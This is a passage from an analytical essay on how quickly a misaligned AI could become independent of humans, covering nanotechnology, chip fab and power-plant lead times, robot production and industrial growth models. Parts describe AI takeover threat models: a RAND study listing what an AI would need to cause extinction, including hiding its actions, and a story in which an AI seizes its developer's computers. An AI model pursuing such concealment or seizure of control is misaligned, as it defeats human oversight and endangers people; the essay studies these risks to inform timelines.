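All the routes so far leave an AI dependent on people until somebody builds it an industry. Bacteria-sized machines that copied themselves from common materials might remove that dependence. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from the same supplement, argues that such machines are possible because living things already contain them. Algae are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that can double in number in less than a day. At one doubling a day, a gram would become a million tonnes in 40 days if nothing limited its growth. The physicist Richard Feynman argued in 1959 that engineers could build on this scale. Eric Drexler's book *Nanosystems* (1992) described machines that would copy themselves every hour and could join into structures as large as power plants.

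An AI with this technology could gain control and outlive humanity without ordering a chip factory. According to the forum post, the work could also stay hidden until it was finished, unlike construction. But the AI would have to invent the machines first, so the window sum would include the time this takes instead of construction time.

*Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that nobody could design a new kind of self-copying nanomachine by thought alone, because people don't yet know enough about nanomachines for such a design to work straight away. An AI would need good laboratories, a series of prototypes and detailed reports on how each failed. In Clymer's story, too, U3's biggest bottleneck is experiments that take days, but it still finishes within months what researchers had expected to take at least a decade.

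The supplement's reply, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, first concedes that faster thinking has diminishing returns. Suppose a shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback and one in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the whole trip still takes an hour and 12 minutes, so it is only two and a half times as fast. Even a much faster car couldn't get the trip below the hour spent in the shop. The supplement then argues that a clever enough AI could also shorten the time spent on experiments, which corresponds to the hour in the shop. It could replace some tests with simulations, run many others at the same time, or build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right.

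The supplement's historical examples support this only in part. The Human Genome Project finished two years early because scientists kept improving their methods, and they mapped most of the genome in the last two years, but the project still took thirteen years. According to the supplement, careful thinkers could tell that Einstein's theory of gravity was right without waiting eight years for the eclipse that tested it, because it already explained Mercury's orbit. But they could check the theory that way only because astronomers had long since recorded the orbit, and there are no such records of how self-copying nanomachines fail.

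*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Epoch AI, 2026) finds it quite plausible that AI will soon leave human experts far behind once it automates AI research, but says that almost nobody has worked out how long such an AI would take to develop nanotechnology. Cotra expects something like nanotechnology a year or two after AI agents take over research, and the supplement guesses that testing won't take very long. Epoch AI recommends choosing a specific technology, stating how many AI workers there are and how fast they think, and then estimating how long they would take to develop it. Until someone does this, nobody can say whether the technology would arrive before an ordinary robot industry or long after it. The supplement's argument doesn't rely on nanotechnology, and the book's takeover scenario leaves it out.

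### Extinction and loss of control

A RAND study published in May 2025 examined whether AI could kill every human being. Michael Vermeer, one of its three researchers, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team hypothesized that people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out for AI to wipe out. They then tried to disprove this by examining whether AI could use nuclear war, disease or climate change to do it.

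They concluded that detonating all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave some people alive. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of the people it infected would leave more than 800,000 survivors, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. They thought a combination of diseases might come close to killing everyone, and a very large release of potent greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, but both would be immensely difficult to bring about.

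According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control over the physical systems that pose the threat, the ability to win people's help and hide its actions for long enough, and the ability to keep operating without people. It would need the last because society would collapse before everyone was dead, and the AI would still have to hunt the survivors. Even an AI that doesn't care about its own future would therefore need machines that can run without people, or it would stop working before it had finished.

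The study deliberately excludes lesser catastrophes, but a much smaller one could be enough for an AI to take control. Another RAND project suggests there might be little warning. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which participants advised an American president during a cyberattack. A week into the game, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's computers and undermining economies and armed forces. Watching construction sites wouldn't have helped the participants, who most wanted faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, tougher infrastructure and a response plan written before the crisis.

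The first premise therefore holds for only one kind of takeover. As argued in the forum post, an AI needs an independent robotic industry only if it is to rule a world without people. The time needed to build that industry may limit how soon an AI could get rid of humanity without endangering itself, unless molecular machinery comes first, but it doesn't limit how soon people could lose control. In Clymer's story, U3 takes over its developer's computers in March 2026. By 2029 it is building nuclear power plants, and the people who might have objected are dead or working for it. Its robots don't outnumber human workers until 2031.

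## How long fabs, power plants and factories take to build

The second premise of the window argument is that the factories and power plants an AI would need take years to build. This is generally true of leading-edge chip fabs, which usually take three to five years to reach full output. Even the fastest builders, in Taiwan, would need more than two and a half years. Power supplies take from a few months to more than ten years, depending on the source. But many of the longest delays come from permits and queues, which a government could remove if it wanted a project badly enough.

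### Project phases and the critical path

A project's lead time runs from the decision to build until the facility reaches its planned output. A company that wants a new factory chooses a site, applies for permits and designs the plant. It orders the machines that take longest to arrive, puts up the building and installs the machines. Staff then test and adjust everything until it runs as designed, a stage called commissioning. Output then rises gradually to the planned level.

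These phases overlap, so adding up their lengths overestimates the total time. The shortest possible lead time is the length of the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. Suppose a factory needs 6 months for permits, 18 for construction, 6 to install its machines and 6 for commissioning, and the main machine arrives 30 months after it is ordered. If the company orders the machine on the first day, the building is ready in month 24, but the machine doesn't arrive until month 30, so the factory is running in month 42. Constructing the building twice as fast would not change that date. If the company could instead get a machine from a cancelled project within a year, the factory would be running in month 36, and faster construction would then bring that date forward.

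Published construction times are hard to compare because they start and stop at different points. Some start when a company applies for permits, and others when it breaks ground. Most stop at first production, when a plant may be making only a small part of its eventual output.

The reason for a delay also matters. Concrete needs time to harden, and a supplier can make only so many machines a year. Other delays may come from waiting for an official to read an application, for earlier customers to get their orders, or for a bank to approve a loan. A builder backed by a determined government could skip the paperwork and get its machines before earlier customers, but it would still have to wait for the concrete to harden.

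### Building a chip fab

A fab needs a large site with little vibration and reliable supplies of water and electricity. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) cites estimates that a modern fab uses about five million gallons of water a day and that a leading-edge one can use as much electricity as 50,000 homes. A fab also needs skilled workers, suppliers and an international airport nearby, which is one reason companies tend to build new fabs next to old ones.

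Semiconductor Digest reports figures for a very large fab from Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, a firm that has worked on close to 300 fabs. Building one takes 30 to 40 million hours of work, 83,000 tons of reinforcing steel and 5,600 miles of cable. The fab costs more than $20 billion, of which the building accounts for $4 billion to $6 billion. The cleanroom, where filtered air keeps dust off the chips, can hold 2,000 machines with an average of 50 pipes and other connections each, or about 100,000 connections in all.

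According to Blaschitz, the time from permits and design to the first wafers is 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe, but a very large fab in Taiwan took only about 20. In Exyte's breakdown, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*, American builders start construction in month 14 and take 24 months, while Taiwanese builders start in month 6 and take 13, for a total of 19. In both places, construction starts before the design is finished.

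The article attributes the difference to slow American permits and the lack of round-the-clock construction. Permits can explain only part of it, because Taiwan saves just 8 of the 19 months before construction starts and the other 11 during construction. An American fab that got its permits and early designs as fast as a Taiwanese one would still take 30 months.

More workers would help with the rest. If each works 2,000 hours a year, a job of 30 to 40 million hours takes 7,500 to 10,000 people for 24 months, or about 14,000 to 18,000 people for 13 months. Taiwanese crews probably need fewer hours, since Blaschitz attributes much of their speed to experience. Their drawings leave out half the detail in a Western drawing, because the crews do this work every day and don't need it.

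Older data show that fabs in the United States have been taking longer to build. VerWey compared 635 fabs built on new sites from 1990 to 2020 and found that they took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. In the United States, the average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while the number of new fabs fell from 55 to 22. In the 2010s, fabs took an average of 675 days in China and 642 in Taiwan. Bigger fabs don't necessarily take longer. China's 32 largest averaged 655 days, though foreign companies such as Samsung and TSMC ran many of the country's advanced plants.

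### Machines, yields and full output

While the building goes up, suppliers make the machines for it. The hardest to replace are ASML's extreme-ultraviolet lithography (circuit-printing) machines. Each fills 40 freight containers, according to VerWey. ASML sold 44 in 2024, so a company that wants dozens more has to wait for ASML to expand or get machines that other chipmakers have ordered. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst noted that ASML had just announced an expansion for 2028. TSMC said that it plans with its suppliers well in advance and doesn't foresee any bottlenecks, but a newcomer would have no such agreements.

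According to Tom's Hardware, once a fab's building is finished, the builder adds equipment such as lifts and air conditioning, then checks that temperature, pressure and humidity stay stable. The production machines can go in only after that. Many take hours to days to install and tune, but the most complex take much longer.

Then the fab has to raise its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A wafer takes about three months to pass through the hundreds of steps of a leading-edge process, so engineers who change an early step may wait that long to see how the finished chips turn out. They can do only about four such rounds a year in sequence, but they save time by testing parts of the process separately and trying many variations at once. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025) cites a Nikkei report that it can take up to a year after installation to qualify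 the production lines and raise output.

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, gave a longer estimate in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). He said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up, with "no shortcuts", which adds up to three to five years. Wei was answering questions about competitors and had a reason to stress how hard the business is, but TSMC's own projects have taken about as long.

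A fab with a new manufacturing process takes longer still. TSMC said in July 2026 that it takes five to seven years to develop a process such as its upcoming A14, build the capacity and ramp it up. A14 is due to enter trial production in 2027 and volume production in 2028, but test memory chips already had yields close to 90 percent by July 2026. Much of the work on yields therefore happens before the production fab opens. An AI that only needed more chips could copy an existing process and avoid those years of development.

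### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC's Arizona site shows how much such schedules can change. TSMC (2020) announced a fab there in May 2020, with construction to start in 2021 and production in 2024. According to Fortune (2024), TSMC couldn't find enough skilled people to install the equipment, had trouble over safety and management, and postponed full production to 2025. TSMC began high-volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024, about four and a half years after the announcement and in the year it had originally planned.

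Good yields were easier to achieve than the rest of the project. Fortune reported in October 2024, before volume production had begun, that early yields in Arizona had surpassed those in Taiwan, while TSMC calls them comparable. The fab was using a process TSMC had already mastered in Taiwan. This suggests that a company can transfer its know-how to a new continent fairly quickly, as long as it can send experienced people.

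The second fab has taken longer. TSMC (2022) announced in December 2022 that construction had started and that production would begin in 2026. GPEC's *TSMC Arizona achieves ‘topping’ milestone on second fab* (2024) reports that the steel frame was complete by February 2024. By then TSMC had delayed production to 2027 or 2028, and it later settled on 2028. Focus Taiwan (2026) reported that in January 2026 Wei moved the date up to the second half of 2027 because American customers were pressing for chips.

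GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that the building was finished in 2025. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) puts the arrival of the machines in the last quarter of 2026. The fab will therefore have spent at least nine months without production machines, and volume production should follow 7 to 14 months after they start to arrive. Some of the time without machines was spent preparing the building, and some of it was probably a business decision, since TSMC found that it could speed up when customers wanted more. Wei said in July that the schedule for further Arizona fabs would also depend on the market.

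The five years from the start of construction to volume production are therefore longer than the work requires. AI chips also need advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, so a fab can run at full speed while its chips wait for another factory to package them. TSMC started early work on its first packaging plant in Arizona only in 2026, and Wei said in July that a shortage of packaging was limiting customers' growth.

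### Gas turbines and transformers

A company that wants a large gas power plant has to wait several years for the turbines. Turbomachinery International (2026) reports that in July 2026 GE Vernova had firm orders for 53 gigawatts of turbines, and customers had reserved production slots for another 63. The company expected to be making 20 gigawatts a year in the third quarter of 2026, 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030. If output rises steadily between those dates, it will make about 113 of those 116 gigawatts by the end of 2030 and the rest in early 2031. Jaffe (2026) also reports deliveries stretching into 2031, with backlogs of 69 gigawatts at Siemens Energy and 35 at Mitsubishi.

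That means a new customer waits four to five years, mostly because other orders come first; a turbine takes less time than that to make. Customers already pay extra for faster delivery, S&P Global reports, and a government could order a manufacturer to serve a favoured project first. By the earlier estimate, running one million AI chips would take about two gigawatts, or five weeks of GE Vernova's output at 20 gigawatts a year. Twenty million chips would need 40 gigawatts, or two years of output. The backlog would therefore hardly slow a small project with priority, but a very large one would be limited by how fast the factories can make turbines.

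Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity so it can travel long distances and then supply factories, are also scarce. In a survey described in IEA's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures*, manufacturers and other companies reported waits of up to four years for large power transformers and two to three years for cables, about twice as long as in 2021. More recent figures are a little better. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* puts 2026 lead times at more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 months for the largest. Power Peak Digest reports that some waits are still three to six years, but that lead times have mostly stopped growing and could shorten as new factories open between 2026 and 2028.

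According to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*, the average wait for a transformer rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 in 2024. The 2021 figure, from before the shortage, gives a rough idea of how long the work itself takes. Transformers hadn't become much harder to make by 2024, so at least 70 of the 120 weeks came from demand exceeding what factories could produce.

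Expanding those factories takes years too. In pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026), an executive at the manufacturer Hitachi Energy said that some equipment for a transformer factory takes two to four years to arrive. New engineers need training because many transformers are custom designs, and the special steel for transformer cores is hard to secure. If a builder needed more transformers than existing factories could make, it might wait three years for the factory equipment and another year for the first transformer. Lead times for ordinary projects don't include this wait because those projects buy from factories that already exist.

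### Connecting to the grid

A new power plant in the United States also has to wait for permission to connect to the grid. The developer files a request, the grid operator studies whether the lines can carry the extra power and what upgrades they need, and the two then sign a connection agreement. In 2025 the median time from request to agreement was well over three years, and the median time to commercial operation was more than five, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of figures that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory published in July 2026. Advanced Energy United (2026) gives a median of 60 months for 2025, compared with 20 months in 2005.

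The queue is slow partly because it is so long. It holds 2,061 gigawatts of proposed generation and storage, most of which will never be built. Of the capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2020, 13 percent was running by the end of 2025 and 75 percent had dropped out. Even among projects with a signed agreement, more than 40 percent withdraw. Grid operators therefore have to study many plants that will never exist, and each withdrawal can change what the remaining projects need.

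The queues to connect power plants to the grid seem to be improving. Developers withdrew more than 750 gigawatts of connection requests in 2025, several grid operators signed record volumes of connection agreements, and some have opened fast tracks for urgently needed plants. According to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026), plants that started up in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5.

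Physical limits account for little of this time. New transmission lines take years, but the IEA finds that permits remain the main cause of delays, especially in rich countries. A builder can also avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating power on site, as xAI did with gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis.

### Solar farms, reactors and mines

Solar farms and batteries are the fastest large sources of power to build. They consist of thousands of identical units, so crews can work on many parts of the site at once, and the first rows of panels can run before the last ones arrive. A large solar farm typically takes one to two years to build. In 2017 Tesla finished a 100-megawatt battery at Hornsdale in South Australia less than 100 days after the parties signed the grid connection agreement. For most projects, getting permits and a grid connection takes longer than construction.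 Of the solar capacity waiting to connect to the American grid, only 32 percent has even a draft connection agreement.

Nuclear reactors are among the slowest power plants to build. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the owners applied for a construction and operating licence in 2008 and received it in 2012. Workers poured the first concrete for unit 3 in 2013, and the reactor entered commercial operation in 2023. The project's problems included faulty work, late components and the bankruptcy of the company that had designed the reactor. China usually needs five to six years from first concrete, and it finished the sixth reactor at Tianwan in under five, between 2016 and 2021. Experienced crews and steady government support can therefore halve the American time. But even experienced crews have to wait for huge steel forgings that few companies can make, build a thick concrete containment and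 test the safety systems one after another, so an AI that needed power within two years would choose another source.

Mines have the longest lead times, but the usual figure overstates the delay. Mines that opened in the 2010s took an average of about 16 years to go from discovery of the deposit to first production. Exploration and feasibility studies took up more than 12 of those years, often while the owner waited for permits, investors or better prices. Construction took only two to three years. At Pilgangoora in Western Australia, the owner first drilled in 2014 and shipped its first lithium ore concentrate in 2018. A builder that needed a mineral urgently would start with deposits that geologists had already mapped.

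### How much of the delay would remain

The table sets the limits that come from engineering and supply chains apart from those that come from law, queues and finance.

| Project | Typical time | Fast case | Physical and supply limits | Legal, queue and financial limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge fab | 3–5 years to full output | 19 months to first wafers in Taiwan, plus about a year to ramp up | Skilled builders, machines, improving yields | Permits, working hours, waiting for demand |
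| More lithography machines | About two years for ASML's next expansion | No wait for machines a fab already has | One supplier and its specialised parts | Earlier customers' orders |
| Gas turbines | 4–5 years for a new order | Weeks of factory output for a small project with priority | Yearly output of three main manufacturers | Reserved slots |
| Large transformers | 2–4 years | About a year, the average wait in 2021 | Factory equipment, core steel, engineers | Order backlog |
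| US grid connection | About 5 years | 20 months, the median in 2005 | New lines and substations | Studies, permits, speculative requests |
| Nuclear reactor | 5–10 years from first concrete | Under 5 years at Tianwan | Forgings, concrete work, safety tests | Licensing, financing, lawsuits |
| Solar farm with batteries | 1–2 years of construction | Under 100 days for the Hornsdale battery | Supply of panels and batteries | Permits and grid connection |
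| Mine | About 16 years from discovery | About 4 years at Pilgangoora | Exploration, 2–3 years of construction | Permits, investors, metal prices |

A government might want a fab and its power supply as fast as possible, whatever the cost, because it fears a rival country or because an AI has gained influence over it. It could waive the permits, move the project to the front of every queue and order everything on the first day. Solar panels, batteries and transformers could be in place within one to two years. The fab would determine how long the whole project took. With Taiwanese builders, it would make its first wafers after 19 months and reach full output after 31 if the ramp-up took only one year. At American construction speeds, it would make its first wafers after 30 months and reach full output after 42 to 54 if construction started early.

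So law and queues explain most of the wait for power but much less of the wait for chips. Even a government with money can't quickly create experienced fab-building crews. The American government supported TSMC's Arizona project from the beginning, and the first fab still ran short of people who could install its machines. The government might do better in an emergency, when it could bring in foreign specialists and pay for night shifts. But anyone who counts on a fab taking five years is relying partly on delays from permits, labour disputes and weak demand, which may not recur.

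A fully independent industry would take longer to build than one fab. The 31-month estimate assumes that ASML keeps delivering machines and that hundreds of other suppliers keep sending parts, chemicals and gases. To do without these companies, an AI would have to reproduce them, and some of their factories need equipment that takes years to make. There is no comparable project on which to base an estimate of the total time. It would probably be well above five years at today's speeds, which is the strongest support that construction times give the window argument.

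### Capacity that already exists

Lead times limit how fast anyone can add capacity, but not how existing capacity is used. TSMC is converting machines that make 5-nanometre chips to make more advanced 3-nanometre chips, and it moves production between fabs of different generations. In the second quarter of 2026, smartphone chips made up 22 percent of its revenue, and high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, made up 66 percent. Judging by revenue, if TSMC gave all its smartphone capacity to high-performance chips, their output might rise by about a third, provided that packaging could keep up. Customers would have to adapt their designs, but the switch would not require any construction.

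A government that wanted two gigawatts of electricity for an AI project tomorrow could take it from existing power stations by cutting off other users. This would cause trouble and people would notice, but they would have hours or days to react instead of the years it takes to build a power plant.

Projects already under way also shorten the wait. TSMC is building 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs in Taiwan over the next several years, and on December 4, 2026 it broke ground on its fifth fab in Arizona. If a misaligned AI appeared in 2029 and gained influence over a fab begun in 2026, most of the lead time would already have passed. People would have only until the fab was finished to notice the danger and act, and for some fabs that would be months.

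## How fast robots and automated industry could multiply

An AI that wanted to replace human workers would need many millions of robots, along with the factories, mines and power plants needed to make and run them. How soon it could have them depends on how fast machines can make more machines. Several researchers estimate that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. The first doubling would take longer, probably about four years, because today's industry makes so few of the machines that make other machines.

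### Build time and doubling time

Going from one million robots to one billion takes about ten doublings, which multiply the number by 1,024. That would take ten years at one doubling a year, or five years at two. If factories built a million robots every year, it would take 999 years.

The doubling time of an industry is different from the time needed to build one plant. It also depends on how much new plant each existing one can supply. Suppose every plant makes enough equipment for *r* new plants a year, and a new plant takes *τ* years to build. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts by Damon Binder of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, gives the resulting growth rate *g*:

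*g* = *r* × e^(−*gτ*)

The doubling time is ln 2 (about 0.69) divided by *g*. If each plant can equip two more a year and each takes three years to build, *g* is 0.48 and the number of plants doubles every 17 months. That is about half the time needed to build a single plant, which is possible because crews start more plants each year while earlier ones are still under construction. If plants took only a year to build but each could equip just a tenth of another plant a year, their number would take more than seven years to double.

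Lead times still matter a lot. If the plants in the first example took no time to build, their number would double every four months instead of every 17. Nothing new opens in the first three years, no matter how fast growth is afterward.

### How many robots the world could make by 2030

Denain and Rivière estimated in April 2026 how many robots the world makes and how many it could make by the end of 2030. They assume that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, making demand for them almost unlimited.

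| Type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Achievable yearly rate, end of 2030 | More ambitious rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | – | – |
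| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | – | – |

The six-month doubling time for humanoids is a poor guide to future growth. Output started from almost nothing, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, since few of the robots can do useful work yet.

Denain and Rivière therefore look at how wars have affected production. American fighter output grew 1.25-fold a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year afterwards. Growth in Soviet tank output rose from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold a year. In the most comparable cases, war multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. They assume that by the end of 2027 the world will be making 200,000 humanoids a year, with output doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. A wartime effort would raise that growth to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold a year. After three years, output would reach between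 9 and 33 million humanoids a year, in line with their own range of 10 to 30 million.

Their final range is lower because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories. A robot factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months to open, but with unlimited money it could take 6 to 9. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai made its first trial cars eight months after groundbreaking. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, but a company can refit an existing car plant in 6 to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build them and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them, so labour would not be the obstacle.

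The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement. The low-to-medium-end humanoid in the study has six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year. Even if robot makers bought all of them, they could build at most 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the number made in 2025. Manufacturers can expand, since making reducers requires neither cleanrooms nor the precision of chipmaking. Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand soared. But a robot with dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers or more, so the robots best able to replace skilled workers could also be the hardest to mass-produce.

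Binder assumes that a robot working around the clock replaces about four full-time workers. If so, one year's output of 10 million robots could do the work of 40 million people, which is in the range of Cotra's guess at how many people today's AI systems depend on. To replace those people, the robots would have to be capable of their particular jobs, and somebody would have to assign the robots to them.

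Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion, so their estimates leave out any speedup from a superintelligent AI. They also mostly set aside robots building robots, which they expect to matter a good deal once many capable robots are at work, and to shorten their timelines after the first few waves of production. Their figures therefore describe the beginning of an automated economy, when people would still do most of the building.

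### Converting car factories

Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, reaches a much higher number by assuming that car factories switch to making robots. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which weigh 135 billion kilograms at 1,500 kilograms each. Todd assumes that the factories could use half of this capacity, by weight, to build 80-kilogram robots. That gives about 840 million robots a year, or roughly a billion, and Todd thinks the switch might take less than five years. It would take far longer without the car factories, because going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes about 17 doublings, or 17 years if output doubles annually.

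Robots would get cheaper as production grew. Todd starts from $100,000 for a humanoid and assumes that each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20 percent, as happened with solar power. After ten doublings, a robot would cost about $10,000. If it worked day and night for three years, the hardware would cost about 40 cents an hour, and demand at that price would be very high.

The weak point is converting car production to robot production by weight, which assumes that a kilogram of robot is no harder to make than two kilograms of car. Making a billion humanoids a year would require six billion planetary reducers (a type of gearbox), 2,000 times what the world makes now. One reader objected that a car plant depends on a region of suppliers, and that a robot with many precise joints is more like a surgical robot than a car. Each robot would also need calibrating. This reader thought that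 going from the laboratory to mass production would take 20 years.

Commenting on Todd's estimate on LessWrong, Daniel Kokotajlo suggested American combat aircraft in the Second World War as a comparison. He guessed that a country mobilising to build robots as if for war could raise output tenfold every year, from 10,000 to a billion in five years, and that superintelligent AI could do it in about a year. Warplane output grew more slowly. According to Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes*, American factories made 921 warplanes in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944. That is a 105-fold increase in five years, compared with 100,000-fold in Kokotajlo's guess. Warplane output doubled about every nine months. At that pace, it would take twelve years to go from 16,000 humanoids a year to a billion.

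Ford's bomber factory at Willow Run in Michigan shows how long a car company can take to reach full production of something new. *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a history of the factory by The Henry Ford museum, dates the start of construction to March 1941 and the first production in parts of the building to that September. The plant took three years to reach its planned rate of about one bomber an hour, making 453 B-24s in 468 working hours in April 1944.

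Much of that time went into learning how to make the aircraft. Ford's engineers found that the existing drawings were incomplete and inconsistent, and replaced 7,500 of them with more than 20,000. The government also kept changing the design, and Ford had to alter the assembly line each time. In September 1944 Ford was planning to raise output to 650 bombers a month, but the government then cut its order because it wanted a newer model. A robot maker would face similar trouble if the design kept improving, as it probably would in the early years. Production of simpler machines can grow faster. Makers of the small, remotely piloted drones used in Ukraine started in workshops and reached an output of more than two million a year.

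### Binder's input-output calculation

Todd starts with the robots, as do Denain and Rivière, but Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) starts with everything the robots would have to produce. Binder supposes that AI can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost, and can therefore control machines that do physical work. Binder assumes no other new technology. Factories keep using the methods of 2017, with robots in place of people.

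The data come from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and his 1945 projection of how much steel the United States would need in 1950 was right to within a couple of percentage points. The American tables for 2017 cover about 400 industries. One entry might show how much electricity goes into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables show the buildings and machines each industry owns.

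Let *x* be a list of what every industry produces in a year. Table *A* gives the goods that each industry uses up per dollar of output, including replacements for worn-out equipment. (Binder's full version keeps the replacements in a separate table.) Table *B* gives the buildings and machines that the industry ties up per dollar of yearly output. After production has used up *Ax*, the economy has (*I* − *A*)*x* left, where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves *x* unchanged. If nobody consumes anything, all of this can go into expansion. An economy growing at rate *g* needs *gBx* of new buildings and machines each year. The fastest possible growth rate is therefore the largest *g* for which

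(*I* − *A*)*x* = *gBx*

has a solution in which no industry's output is negative and at least one is positive.

Suppose a single industry makes machines out of machines. To produce a dollar's worth of machines a year, it needs a dollar's worth in place and uses up 40 cents' worth. That leaves 60 cents' worth for expansion, so its growth rate *g* is 0.6 per year, and it doubles every 0.693 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.16 years, or about 14 months.

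Binder's results for the whole economy are close to this. The table gives figures from *The AI Industrial Explosion* for factories that run around the clock with normal stops for maintenance. Each row adds one obstacle to those above it.

| Obstacle added | Growth rate *g* | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None, with free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
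| Mining and fossil fuels need twice as much capital | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

With today's shift patterns, the figure in the fourth row would be about 18 months. The delays average one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Builders commit their materials gradually, so an average delay of six months means about a year of construction. Even if buildings took four years to construct, an average delay of two years, and equipment had an average delay of six months, the doubling time would be 18 months, before any allowance for costlier mining.

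The result doesn't depend much on the price of robots either. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the doubling time without delays rises from 11 months to 18. Doubling times calculated from tables for 16 rich countries, including the United States, range from 1.0 to 1.8 years with free labour. Energy matters more. Quadrupling the economy would largely exhaust the world's oil. Without delays, an economy that ran on solar panels and batteries instead would double in about 18 months.

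*The AI Industrial Explosion* also considers how automated factories could change their methods. They could do without offices, use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and return to older processes that needed more workers but less equipment, since robot workers would be cheap. Binder's central estimate with such changes is a doubling every four to eight months. This is less certain than the one-year figure because it depends on how much engineers could reduce the cost of each kind of machine.

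The economists Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, even if people still did all the research. Most economists expect AI to raise growth far less, but Binder thinks this is because they don't expect full automation. The tables make it hard to argue that fully automated factories would multiply too slowly to matter, though they don't show whether full automation will happen.

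### Why the first doubling is the slowest

The one-year figure applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Machinery accounts for 1.1 percent of American output today but would account for 17 percent in an economy arranged to grow as fast as possible. Primary metals would rise from 0.6 percent to nearly 7 percent, and construction from under 5 percent to almost 20 percent. Much of today's industry makes consumer goods and services that can't be used to build factories, so the economy would first have to expand industries such as machinery, metals and construction.

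*The AI Industrial Explosion* illustrates this with a simple model. Investors divert a share *i* of ordinary output each year to a new automated sector, which also reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate *g*. If a dollar of yearly output requires *k* dollars of capital, the new sector becomes as large as the old economy after

*t* = (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *gk*/*i*)

years. Take *g* = 0.6 and *k* = 3. If investors divert 13 percent of output, roughly what the United States now spends on physical capital, *t* is four and a half years. If they divert only 0.1 percent, it is twelve and a half. Cutting the investment to a 130th of its size therefore makes the wait less than three times as long, because the sector soon does most of its own investing. A small group with a fully automated industry could catch up with a much larger economy, though it would need more than a decade.

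Binder then models the change industry by industry, on the condition that people's consumption doesn't fall. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the essential industries to expand, since they are already large and need a lot of capital. With today's shift patterns, their output takes 4.3 years to double, another 1.9 to double again and another 1.5 to double a third time. If plants ran around the clock and new ones opened without delay, the first doubling would take 2.4 years. With realistic construction delays, it would take about four. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because those industries start so small. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

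Taking over existing buildings hardly helps. Much of the economy's surplus is housing, which is no use for making machinery, and most other buildings are used to produce things people need. Even if builders could recover nearly all the value of what they tore down, they would save only a few months.

These early years are the best chance to notice the growth and slow it, since each later doubling would leave less time to react. But they might not feel like an emergency. Binder expects investors to compete for machinery and construction workers, idle factories to reopen, and perhaps more people to take factory jobs while the boom lasts.

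### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Binder's calculation starts once machines can do all the work. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought expect physical production to grow a good deal before that. They divide the growth into three stages: people working under AI direction, factories run entirely by robots, and nanotechnology.

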